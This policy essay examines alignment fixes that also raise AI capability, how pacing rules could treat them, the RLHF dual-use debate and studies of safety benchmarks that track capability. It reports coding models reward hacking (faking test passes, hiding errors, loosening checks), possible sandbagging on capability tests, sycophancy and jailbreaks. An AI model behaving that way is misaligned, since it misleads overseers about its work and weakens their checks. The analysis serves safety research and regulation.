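# Alignment fixes that also raise AI capability, and how pacing rules can treat them

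## How one change can improve alignment and capability, and why that troubles a pacing rule

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Capability is how well a system can perform tasks, whatever it is inclined to do. A model that could write a working computer virus but refuses to is capable and, in that respect, aligned. A model that tries to help but keeps getting sums wrong is aligned in what it tries to do, but it is not very capable. An alignment fix is a change that developers make to a model or its training to improve its alignment.

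The distinction matters to lawmakers because support grew in 2026 for pacing, which means deliberately controlling how fast the most capable AI systems of the day ("frontier" AI) gain capability, without necessarily stopping them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave the usual reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies should slow their capability gains so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up. By then, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter on pacing, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A pause halts development and resumes it later, whereas pacing, as the policy writer Leicht describes it in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), means moving faster when institutions can cope and slower when they can't.

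One tool for this is a gating rule, which forbids a further step until the developer meets a stated condition. *Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal, offers a simple example. If a developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses certain research and other developers pause related work. They resume only once adequate precautions are in place.

Slowing capability until alignment catches up is simple enough if the two advance separately. But some alignment fixes also raise capability, and these coupled fixes cause difficulty for a pacing rule.

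### Reward hacking as the first example

Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automatic check scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The check is usually a set of tests that the program must pass. Reward hacking means scoring well on a training signal or test without doing the intended task. Crude examples include editing the tests or falsely reporting that they passed.

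*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on coding models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes subtler cases. In one, the model had to fix a bug in pytest, a Python testing tool. It installed a newer release of pytest and inspected the source code, which already contained the fix. A patch copied from there would pass the tests, and training would then reward the model for looking up answers.

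*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found that 57.1% of the judges' verdicts on agents' final submissions were "reward hacking". The tasks were built to tempt agents, so the rate is a poor guide to how often they cheat in ordinary use. A prompt that stressed valid work lowered the rate by only about six percentage points. Since prompting helps so little, developers are left with changing the training itself.

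Suppose the developer makes such a change and the model stops faking test results. The model is now more honest, since users can believe it when it reports that all tests passed. The same change also makes the model more useful, because the effort it spent on faking now goes into the repair.

### Four routes from a fix to more capability

The faked tests illustrate the most direct route, in which the fix itself improves task performance. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) added a judge that filtered out badly specified training tasks and a monitor that watched how the model reached its answers. On three variants of SWE-bench, a benchmark of bugs from real software projects, the share of tasks the model solved by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share it solved cleanly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. Because the team added both at once, nobody can tell from these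 figures how much of the gain came from the monitor, the part that most resembles an alignment fix.

If both shares refer to the same set of tasks, the raw pass rate fell from about 69% to about 61%, while honest performance rose by 20 points. So whether this fix raised capability depends on whether hacked passes count.

A fix can also make a model fit to sell without changing its performance. Xiaomi's developers compared training with and without an automatic grader that ranked passing solutions by quality and gave confirmed hacks no reward. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, models trained without the grader increasingly hid errors and relaxed validation checks when under pressure to pass tests. Models trained with it tended to write smaller patches that stayed within the request and were easier to maintain, which is what paying customers want. Sales pay for chips and staff, and users also provide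 useful feedback. The Qwen Team turned feedback from real users into training data and gained 13.3 percentage points on one private benchmark. In 2022 and 2023, critics of training on human feedback similarly complained that alignment work had given companies a product.

A method developed for one model can also be reused on later ones, and by any competitor if the developer publishes it. Xiaomi built an AI "hack agent" to search the training environments for leaked answers and other weaknesses, and repeated the search after each round of repairs until the agent could find no more. The repaired environments can then be used to train the next model too. The Qwen Team go further, arguing that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve, so developers must keep rebuilding their checks. They call this work core infrastructure for training. If they are right, further progress by reinforcement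 learning depends on preventing reward hacking, at least in coding.

Lastly, an alignment fix can raise capability by letting a company trust its models with more research. A company can delegate to AI systems only as much research as it can check or is willing to take on faith. If it trains a model to stop faking results, it can leave the model unsupervised for longer on the experiments that lead to its successor. Taken far enough, this delegation becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes the model as the best-aligned it had released and also as one that people use more autonomously than any before it. The report does not attribute the more autonomous use to the better alignment, and the model's greater skill is an obvious alternative explanation.

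When safety work makes the same model or later ones more capable, researchers call the gain a capability spillover or a "capabilities externality". Only the direct route puts the gain in the repaired model, where a test could detect it on the day of the fix. Through the other three routes, the gain appears later, often in a different model and sometimes at a different company.

### An invented case: from 98 to 102

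Suppose a regulator forbids any model that scores above 100 on a capability index. A developer has a model that scores 98 and misbehaves 8% of the time in tasks where misbehaviour could do harm. The developer finds a fix that cuts this rate to 2% but also raises the model's score to 102.

Is the model at 102 more dangerous? Expected harm per risky task is the failure rate multiplied by the average harm of a failure. Let *H* be that average before the fix and *H′* the average after it:

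- before: 0.08 × *H*
- after: 0.02 × *H′*

The second product is smaller, and expected harm therefore falls, as long as harm per failure less than quadruples (*H′* < 4*H*). A gain of four index points could quadruple it if the gain included the ability to break into computer systems that the model couldn't breach before, but otherwise so small a gain seems unlikely to.

The average harm per failure can also jump even if capability doesn't increase. Suppose the old model fails 80 times in 1,000 risky tasks. Seventy of these failures are faked tests that cause one unit of harm each, and ten are serious acts of sabotage that cause 100 units each, for a total of 1,070 units. The fix removes 60 of the faked tests and none of the sabotage, which leaves 20 failures and 1,010 units of harm. The failure rate has dropped by three quarters, from 8% to 2%, but total harm has dropped by less than 6%,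 because the average harm per failure has risen from about 13 units to about 50. A regulator would need to know which failures the fix removed before being much reassured by the 2% rate.

The comparison also holds the number of risky tasks constant, but people give more work to a model they trust. If they give the repaired model three times as many risky tasks, and each failure does twice the harm, total expected harm rises by half. Anthropic described roughly this situation with Mythos Preview. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* recounts that the company judged the model its best-aligned to date and also the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. This is possible because a more capable model can do more harm when it fails. Anthropic compares it to a seasoned mountain guide, who may put clients in greater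 danger than a careless novice would.

The largest omission is the gain that passes to later models. The sum covers one model at 102 and has no term for a successor that arrives sooner because the fix brought in revenue, supplied a training method or freed the model to do research. Including that term could raise expected harm, but it could also lower it if the same fix makes the successor better behaved, and the example doesn't show which effect is bigger. This is a serious gap for a pacing rule, which is supposed to control how fast successors arrive.

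### What the rule-maker can do with the fix

The regulator in the example could forbid the fix, exempt it, count its capability gain against a budget, or judge it by its net effect on risk.

Forbidding the fix is the easiest rule to administer, because the fixed model scores 102 and the limit is 100. But the developer may then use the model that misbehaves 8% of the time and not the one that misbehaves 2% of the time. The developer might try to lower the score by two points by removing an unrelated skill, but that costs money and assumes the skill can be removed without affecting others. The problem is worse if a developer may pass 100 only after bringing misbehaviour below 3%, because the developer needs the fix to meet that condition but can't apply the fix until the condition is met.

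Exempting alignment work removes that deadlock, but it gives every developer near the limit a reason to relabel capability work as alignment. Developers would hardly need to lie. Xiaomi's programme for training better coding models includes cleaning up the environments, auditing for hacks and grading the quality of solutions, and a company lawyer could describe a good part of it as preventing reward hacking. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects that most research will mix safety and capability work and that a regulator would find the two very hard to separate, partly because the company knows so much more about its own research. A bare exemption also doesn't limit how much a fix can raise capability, so it would cover a fix that lifts the index from 98 to 120 as well as one that lifts it to 102.

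Under a budget, the regulator might allow a company ten points of progress a year, and this fix would use four. The company could make the fix, and the capability gain would still count toward the limit. But fixes would compete with everything else the company could do with its points, and it may prefer to use four points on new skills it can sell. The regulator could count alignment fixes at fewer points, but developers would then argue again about which changes are alignment fixes, though with less at stake.

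Judging the net effect means approving the fix if it lowers total risk. This addresses the question that matters, but an assessor has to estimate how bad the remaining failures are, how much more work people will give the model, and how the fix will affect the model's successors. These quantities are still unknown in the sum above.

### Limits on inputs, on measured capability and on assessed risk

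Which of these choices a regulator has depends a good deal on what the rule limits.

Some rules limit developers' inputs, such as computing power, staff, or help from AI. The AI Futures Project suggests, as one option, that companies devote at least 70% of their computing power to serving outside customers, which leaves less for research. Another option would allow only models that finished training about nine months earlier to assist with AI research. Anthropic has imposed a much milder limit of this kind on itself. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, would apply a limit only past a set threshold, when government would encourage companies to move resources from risky automated AI research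 to wider use of existing AI or to research that makes automation safer.

Under a pure input limit, nobody has to ask whether the invented fix raised the index, because the developer may spend its permitted computing power on anything. Disputes begin when the rule favors some uses over others, because somebody then has to decide whether work on the fix was safety research. An input limit also fails to stop a fix that raises capability a lot but uses hardly any computing power. Leicht says input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but objects that they look fairly easy to game.

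Other rules limit measured capability, as the index in the example does. Under such a rule, the fix counts as four points against the limit, whatever the developer calls the research and even though misbehaviour falls from 8% to 2%. These rules also depend on accurate measurement. The AI Futures Project worries that companies might train models to underperform on the tests, though it expects auditors to be able to catch this. Reward hacking inflates scores instead, so a regulator who read only raw pass rates would have recorded the Qwen Team's fix as a loss of capability.

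Only a limit on assessed risk could allow the fix on the grounds that misbehaviour fell. In the AI Futures Project's version, outside assessors with employee-level access estimate the danger from a company's operations over a coming period, and the company must stay under a ceiling, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. The group considers this the best regime if government runs it well. It also warns that companies will pressure the assessors, and that a government could abuse a regime based on subjective judgement more easily than one based on a fixed share of computing power.

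Actual proposals combine different kinds of rules. The legislative outline in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, includes both risk assessments and speed limits against full recursive self-improvement. The AI Futures Project would begin with the crudest limits and move towards risk assessment as government gets better at it, so how a rule treats a fix that improves both alignment and capability could depend on the year a developer finds it.

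## 2022 and 2023: the dispute over training on human feedback

Before pacing became a political cause, researchers were already arguing about alignment fixes that also raise capability. Much of the argument was about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. OpenAI researchers applied RLHF to language models as alignment work, and it then helped turn those models into chatbots that the public wanted to use.

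### How the training works

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text on web pages, which doesn't teach it to do what a user asks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked OpenAI's GPT-3, in French, to write a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 instead wrote three more story assignments. A model of the same size wrote the story after training on human feedback.

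The training has three steps:

1. Contractors write good answers to sample prompts, and the developer trains the model to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to a prompt (four to nine, in OpenAI's case) and a contractor ranks them. The developer uses these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer.
3. The language model answers new prompts and the reward model scores the answers. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

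The reward model gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*). Training fits the scores so that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)). A lead of one point means a 73% chance, and a lead of three points means 95%. In the third step the language model learns to maximise

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log [π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)]

where π is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, π₀ is the probability that the model from step one gave to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the model close to where it started. Without it, the model would drift towards answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes, which is reward hacking again.

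OpenAI called the result InstructGPT. Human judges preferred the answers of its smallest version, which has 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks such as summarising, where answers should use only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT's answers included made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Training the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3.

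RLHF let developers train for goals that nobody can write down as a formula, which made it both an alignment method and a way to make a product. It is less clear that it raised capability in the strict sense of how well a model *can* perform tasks, because GPT-3 already had much of the skill. Ouyang and colleagues show GPT-3 failing a question about a piece of code, but note that it gets that question right about half the time. RLHF also lowered scores on some standard benchmarks, an early example of the alignment tax. The spillover disputed in 2023 therefore came mostly through sales and investment.

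InstructGPT was also unsafe in some ways. OpenAI prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, and the model mostly followed users' instructions, even when doing so could cause harm. When the researchers asked for maximally biased text, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

### Splitting a goal, or measuring a ratio

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gave examples of safety and capability advancing each other. Pretraining makes a model more accurate and also more robust, and an agent that understands the world better is less likely to cause accidents. In the other direction, training a model to satisfy its users, for example with RLHF, will probably make it more capable, because "users prefer smarter models".

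They suggest separating out the parts of a safety goal that don't also raise capability. They divide truthfulness, for example, into accuracy, calibration and honesty. Suppose a model answers 100 medical questions, gets 70 right and expresses certainty about all of them. It becomes more accurate if it gets 80 right, which is a capability gain. It becomes better calibrated if it still gets 70 right but lowers its stated confidence to 70%. It becomes more honest if it stops asserting things it doesn't believe. They advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty, because neither requires the model to know more medicine. InstructGPT showed a small change of this kind. When a prompt told it to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, it was more likely than GPT-3 to give up an informative answer to avoid a false one.

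Honesty is easier to separate from capability on a test than in use. A doctor can get more done with a model that flags its guesses, and an honest model can still lead to more capable ones if people delegate research to it.

Where a goal won't split, Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to improve the safety-capabilities ratio: how much a piece of work improves safety relative to how much it advances capability. A researcher should measure a method's effect on a safety metric and also on some stand-in for general capability, such as accuracy in classifying images, and report both. More cautious researchers should try to avoid spillovers altogether. Many other people are already advancing capability, the argument goes, so safety research should add something that wouldn't have come along with their progress by default. The detection of unusual inputs is their example. More accurate image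 classifiers tend to be better at it, but some methods improve detection without improving accuracy. (In 2024 a larger team that included both of them checked many more safety benchmarks for this kind of correlation.)

They anticipated the objection that safety researchers must help build more capable systems because some safety problems appear only in those systems. They answered that many neglected problems could already be studied, and that safety researchers could wait for others to make systems more capable.

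The paper ends with a checklist of fifteen questions for authors. Some concern how the work reduces existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival or long-term potential. Others concern the balance with capability. Authors must name a way in which their work could hasten dangerous AI, and tick a box if it helps with any of a long list of general goals. That list includes helpfulness and "executing clear instructions", so the box would have applied to InstructGPT. The checklist has no scoring rule, and a tick is not in itself a judgment against the work.

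Authors also tick a box if their method trades off strongly against capability, since companies under competitive pressure won't adopt such a method without firm regulation. Adversarial training, which trains an image classifier on inputs designed to fool it, gets this tick in one of the completed examples because it lowers ordinary accuracy and takes more compute. Ouyang and colleagues used the same reasoning in favour of RLHF, arguing that it was likely to be adopted because it reduced performance only slightly. The ideal fix would leave capability unchanged. Companies will adopt a fix that raises capability without being made to, unlike one that lowers it.

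Another completed example concerns a set of text adventure games for testing moral behaviour. Its developers had also sped up a widely used software library for running language models. Hendrycks and Mazeika disclose this but leave the capability box empty because other tools already offered similar speed. They did not count the spillover because it would have happened anyway. The next year's dispute was about how far that reasoning can extend.

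### Would others have done it anyway?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Two months later Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and led the team for part of that time, defended the work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He argued that researchers can hardly make progress on the harder alignment problems until they have built the basic solution and watched it fail. Several more ambitious proposals also use RLHF's main component, a reward learned from expensive human judgement.

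He gave several reasons for thinking the side effects were small. Imitating good answers works nearly as well as RLHF, so RLHF wasn't yet very important to revenue. As it became more important, others became more certain to develop it. Safety researchers are a small share of the field and aren't trying to speed it up. Holding RLHF back would also create an "overhang", in which people would underestimate what their models could do and then catch up abruptly when they found out. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He also said that work on RLHF isn't automatically good, and that each project needs its own argument that it addresses an important failure.

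In the comments, a reader whom Christiano calls Oliver put the effect of ChatGPT on AI development at about $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano replied that this was 2% to 5% of Oliver's own estimate of total AI investment, and that without the ChatGPT release powerful AI might have come one to four weeks later. Oliver estimated a delay of 8 to 16 weeks and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, or at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought that a chatbot trained by imitating good dialogues would have caused a similar stir, because people were impressed by a free and simple chat interface to a model they had underestimated.

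Christiano and Oliver disagreed largely about how good the substitutes for RLHF were. InstructGPT won 73% of comparisons against a version that had only the imitation step. That is a clear margin, but it is little evidence about revenue. OpenAI had also trained a later model to imitate the outputs that people rated highest, and Christiano judged its RLHF successor a real but modest improvement. But the rating method also uses human feedback, and one commenter counted it as a kind of RLHF. Oliver's best evidence was that the only other capability-focused company to have set up RLHF by then was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. He also pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which insulted its users in early 2023 and which people guessed Microsoft had trained without RLHF. That is weak evidence, because the guess might be wrong, and Microsoft might just have trained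 it badly.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, argued against the general form of Christiano's argument. Conjecture said that few researchers work at the cutting edge, so an obvious idea can go unused for years, and that small accelerations add up if every alignment researcher excuses one. It saw no real difference between closing an overhang and discovering a new capability. Because capability work already brings money and prestige, Conjecture wanted an overwhelming case for any such work done in the name of alignment, not just a plausible one like Christiano's.

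Conjecture also claimed that a small early push grows into a large one because progress is roughly exponential. A commenter on Conjecture's post who had worked on alignment at DeepMind replied that this is wrong if the concern is time. The algebra supports the commenter. If capability grows as *C* = *C*₀e^(*kt*), a sudden gain of a fraction *g* brings every later threshold forward by the same amount, ln(1 + *g*)/*k*. If capability doubles every year, a 1% gain brings danger about five days closer, whether it was three years away or thirty.

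The result changes if growth is faster than exponential, as another commenter suspected it might be. Suppose capability grows at a rate proportional to its square, so that it becomes infinite at a finite date. A 1% gain then removes about 1% of the remaining time, which is 36 days if ten years remain and under four days if one year remains. Early pushes therefore matter more. Recursive self-improvement most resembles this case, so Conjecture's conclusion may still hold even though its graph didn't support it.

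*Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* (2023) raises another objection to the idea that safety researchers are too small a share of the field to add much to AI capability. Hundreds of thousands of people work on AI, but a major machine-learning conference in 2022 had only about 50 papers on making deep learning robust, and fewer still dealt with the kind of robustness that would matter for very advanced systems. By this reckoning, the relevant group is about ten people. That number is a guess, but the group does seem to be much smaller than the whole field, because alignment researchers choose topics for their relevance to powerful AI, which also selects for relevance to building it.

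### Dual use as a ratio

By this time people on both sides were talking about ratios. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio*, a short post, objects to asking whether RLHF is an alignment technique or a capability technique, because it is both. According to the post, the complaint against RLHF is that it mainly provides the alignment a company needs to sell a chatbot, and too little of the alignment needed to keep a superintelligent system from killing everyone. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* calls discussing safety and capability separately a false dichotomy, but accepts that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress must rise. Gooen and Shovelain, in *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects*, had earlier modelled how much general AI knowledge a project can produce per unit of safety knowledge and still do more good than harm.

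An invented example shows how such a limit arises. Suppose AI becomes dangerous when capability reaches 100 units, and people can control it if alignment has also reached 100 by then. Capability is at 60 and gains 10 a year, which leaves four years. Alignment is at 40 and gains 12 a year, so it will have reached only 88 by then.

Now a project adds 40 units of alignment and 10 of capability, a ratio of four to one. The capability gain brings the deadline a year closer, so the 12 units of alignment that other people would have produced in that year are lost. Alignment still reaches 116 by the deadline, 28 more than without the project. In general, a project helps if its ratio of alignment to capability is higher than the field's, which here is 12 to 10.

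But even with a good ratio, the project has cut the remaining time from four years to three, so legislators have a year less to prepare. The benefit also depends on whether the alignment gained is the right kind. If only a quarter of those 40 units help with controlling dangerous systems, as critics of RLHF might say, alignment reaches 86 and the project has done slight harm.

The verdict also changes with what would have happened otherwise:

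| Without the project | Alignment the project adds | Capability it adds | Change in alignment at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody does either part | 40 | 10 | +28 |
| Others do all of it six months later | 0 after six months | 0 after six months | 0 |
| Others soon make the capability gain only | 40 | 0 | +40 |
| Others soon make the alignment gain only | 0 | 10 | −12 |

Every row describes the same project, with the same measured ratio. Christiano's position lies between the second and third rows. He argued that RLHF was coming anyway, and that doing it early and for alignment's sake gave harder research a head start. A commenter under his post objected that if others would have done the work, it was merely neutral. The objection is right about the arithmetic in the second row, but the arithmetic leaves out what people do with the six months. Alignment researchers can use that time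 to find out where the method fails, while investors can put money into larger models.

Although a regulator can measure how much capability a fix adds to a model, no measurement shows which row the fix belongs in. The developer asking for permission also has an incentive to say that its competitors were about to adopt the same fix.

### Safe enough to release

At the end of 2023 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), a study of how alignment work can backfire. The study strongly favoured alignment work but described four dangers. Such work can advance capability more than safeguards, create a false sense of security, make a system a better tool for an owner with bad intentions, or make a system just safe enough for its developer to release.

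They call the first of these the relative progress problem. Besides the routes through sales and delegated research, they warn that grant-seekers may present capability research as alignment research, and that insights from alignment research can leak into capability research. One team said its work on letting models handle longer texts would not have been possible without inspiration from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Guest and colleagues doubt that such leaks matter much overall, since so many people are deliberately trying to build more capable systems.

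Guest and colleagues advised governments and charities to fund the alignment work that reduces risk most per unit of added usefulness, because companies will pay for the useful kind themselves. A single technique, such as RLHF, can be used for both kinds of work. OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible, and a tester who posed as an anti-AI radical got that version to suggest assassinating named leaders in the field. A second round of RLHF then made the model more harmless. The first round improved the product much more than the second, and a funder could have supported the second alone. A funder with a large budget will run out of such opportunities, though, and Guest and colleagues accept that it would then have to support work that reduces risk less for the usefulness it adds.

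They call the problem of a system just safe enough to release the "dangerous valley". It arises because a developer collects much of the profit from a system but bears only part of the damage from a disaster. Suppose releasing a model would earn its developer $1 billion and a catastrophe would cost the developer $10 billion. The developer will release it if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%. If society as a whole would gain $2 billion from the release and lose $1,000 billion in a catastrophe, the release is worthwhile for society only if that chance is below 0.2%.

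At a 20% risk, the developer doesn't release the model, so it harms nobody. If an alignment fix cuts the risk to 5%, the model is four times safer and the developer releases it, at an expected cost to society of $50 billion. A better fix that cuts the risk to 0.1% would make the release worthwhile for everyone. A fix that leaves the risk between 0.2% and 10% can make the world more dangerous.

This is a problem for any rule based on comparing a model's failure rates before and after a fix, as in the earlier example where misbehavior fell from 8% to 2%. That comparison assumes the developer would have used the worse model. If the developer would have withheld it, the fix raises expected harm from zero. The valley can also occur before release, when a developer decides whether a model is safe enough to continue training.

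Forbidding the fix would be a poor response, because more alignment is the way out of the valley. Guest and colleagues recommend licensing, which lets a regulator block releases that are riskier than society will accept. The developer could then make the 5% model and keep working on it, but couldn't release it until the risk had fallen much further.

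## 2024: testing whether safety benchmarks measure anything but capability

A regulator who blocks risky releases, or who slows capability until alignment catches up, needs to measure alignment. A measure is little use for this if developers can raise it just by training larger models. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, found this weakness in about half of the safety benchmarks they checked. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety.

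### One capability score from twelve tests

The team studied 26 chat models and, separately, 27 base models, which are trained only to predict text. The models ranged from half a billion to 180 billion parameters. The team ran each one on twelve capability tests, on subjects such as school mathematics, medicine and common sense.

Principal component analysis reduces the twelve results to one number per model. The team first rescaled the results on each test to an average of zero and an equal spread, so that no test would dominate just because its scores vary more. The analysis then chooses twelve weights, whose squares add up to one, so that the weighted sum

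score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

varies as much as possible from model to model. Here *z*₁ is a model's rescaled result on the first test, and so on. If models that do well on one test also do well on the others, this single sum captures most of the differences between them. It captured 71% of the variance among the chat models and 78% among the base models. The approach still seems to work on newer systems: *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a study of recent frontier models, puts the figure at 79%.

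For each safety benchmark, the team ranked the models by capability score and again by safety result, and compared the two orders using Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, this is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. A value of 1 means that the two orders are the same, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. The team also compared the safety results with training compute, for the 21 chat models where they could find or estimate it. As a yardstick, they note that results on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 0.82. They counted anything below 0.40 as low.

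### What rose with capability and what fell

These are some of the results for chat models. A positive number means that more capable models looked safer. The calibration figures are correlations with accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Area | Benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with people's preferences | MT-Bench | 0.79 | 0.80 |
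| Alignment with people's preferences | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Supervising stronger models | QuALITY | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Ethics | ETHICS (moral knowledge) | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Ethics | MACHIAVELLI (conduct in text games) | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Ethics | Avoiding sycophancy | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| Calibration | Brier score | 0.96 | – |
| Calibration | RMS calibration error | 0.20 | – |
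| Robustness | ANLI (deliberately tricky text) | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Robustness | Jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| Bias | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.37 | −0.18 |
| Dangerous knowledge | WMDP, biology | −0.88 | −0.91 |

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena score models on human preference, as judged by people or by a model standing in for them. Training on human feedback optimizes for much the same thing, and people prefer more capable models. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and models with more knowledge avoid more of them.

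The clearest drop in safety scores among more capable models was on WMDP, which asks questions related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It gives a higher safety score to a model that gets fewer right, so scores are bound to fall as models learn more. More capable models were also more sycophantic, meaning that they tended to repeat a user's opinion back to them. Scores on MACHIAVELLI, which measures harmful and power-seeking conduct, fell too, though they hardly varied between models. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, worked slightly better on more capable models, but the correlation was low.

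Whether a calibration benchmark measured anything but capability depended almost entirely on the formula. RMS calibration error compares a model's confidence with its actual rate of success, while the Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. Lower is better on both. Suppose one model gets 70 questions out of 100 right and is always 70% confident, while another gets 90 right and is always 100% confident. The first is perfectly calibrated, so its RMS calibration error is zero, compared with 0.10 for the second. But the second has the better Brier score, 0.10 compared with 0.21, because its higher accuracy outweighs its overconfidence. A developer could therefore report better "calibration" on the Brier score just by making its model more accurate.

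BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions whose text supplies the answer, for comparison with its ambiguous ones. Scores on the unambiguous questions correlate at 0.77 with capability, yet Ren and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind has reported those scores as a safety metric.

A high correlation can also mean that a benchmark is a poor test of the property. QuALITY is a set of questions about long texts, which researchers use in experiments on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. More capable models answer more of the questions correctly. But these experiments test whether a weaker judge can tell a stronger model's right answers from its wrong ones, and the stronger model's accuracy doesn't measure that. Ren and colleagues conclude that many supervision methods are repackaged capability work, but their figures show only that this benchmark can't distinguish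 the two.

### The case for working on what scale doesn't solve

The team advises safety researchers to work on problems that will remain as models grow, such as jailbreaks, and to leave common misconceptions to capability researchers. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary for other researchers, the team adds that safety work may get only a small compute budget once AI systems automate AI research, and that using it to make models smarter would be a waste.

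"Safetywashing" argues that measurements should settle what counts as safety research, because verbal arguments can support either side. Some people say alignment concerns how easily developers can direct a model, not how much it can do. Others reply that satisfying people's preferences requires smarter models. On robustness, one can argue that resisting poison doesn't make a person cleverer, or that a superintelligent system would never be fooled by a slightly altered picture. Neither argument explains why the correlation with general capability was 0.82 for ANLI and −0.31 for jailbreaks.

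Scores on tests of what models know mostly rose with capability, while scores on tests of how they tend to behave mostly didn't. The team noticed this distinction in the ethics results but warned against relying on it, and later evidence supports the warning. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models' behaviour under pressure in 904 scenarios, such as whether a model sticks to a sound criticism of a business plan when the user claims expertise. Across the 19 models with a rating on a general capability index, overall alignment correlated with capability at 0.72, though self-preservation ran against the general pattern.

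The team would like training methods that make as many safety properties as possible improve as models grow, so that researchers can move on to other problems. They see a high correlation between a safety property and capability as a reason for safety researchers to leave that property alone, not as evidence that work on it is harmful. They also deny that greater capability makes AI safer overall, because it increases knowledge useful for weapons as well as truthfulness.

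If a safety property improves only when capability does, a pacing rule that slows capability also delays improvement in that property. Whether this is true of any property in the table depends on what caused its correlation with capability.

### Five invented models

Suppose five developers each have one model:

| Model | Capability score | Safety test | Hours of safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
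| A | −4 | 50 | 1,000 |
| B | −2 | 58 | 2,000 |
| C | 0 | 63 | 3,000 |
| D | 2 | 74 | 5,000 |
| E | 4 | 71 | 4,000 |

Only D and E are out of order, by one place each, so Σ*d*² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. In nine of the ten pairs of models, the more capable one has the better safety result, so the test is a bad way to show that a developer has done anything for safety beyond making its model more capable.

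But the safety results correlate even more closely with hours of safety training, and could be entirely due to that training. Newer models are usually both more capable and more heavily safety-trained, so a regulator can't tell from a correlation across models which of the two improved the results.

If C's developer finds an alignment fix that raises C's safety result from 63 to 80 and leaves its capability unchanged, the correlation across the five models drops to 0.6. If the other four developers then copy the fix and their models also gain 17 points, the correlation returns to 0.9, even though every model has become safer without becoming more capable.

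Rank correlation also ignores the size of the differences. If the safety scores had been 70.1, 70.2, 70.3, 70.5 and 70.4, the correlation would still be 0.9, but the differences would be too small to present as a breakthrough. And with only five models, two unrelated rankings will have a correlation of at least 0.9 one time in 24, so a researcher who tried 24 unrelated tests would expect one to look like a capability benchmark by chance.

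### How stable the correlations are

*Safetywashing* covers several times as many models as the invented example, so its correlations are less likely to be due to chance. Its results still depend on how developers trained those models. For jailbreaks written by people, the correlation was −0.79 among base models and −0.31 among chat models. Base models haven't had chat training, which often teaches refusals, so a more capable one probably just gives a more competent answer to a harmful request. On BBQ's ambiguous questions, the correlation was 0.31 for base models and −0.37 for chat models. Ren and colleagues say most of their results were similar for the two groups, but recommend checking again as training methods change.

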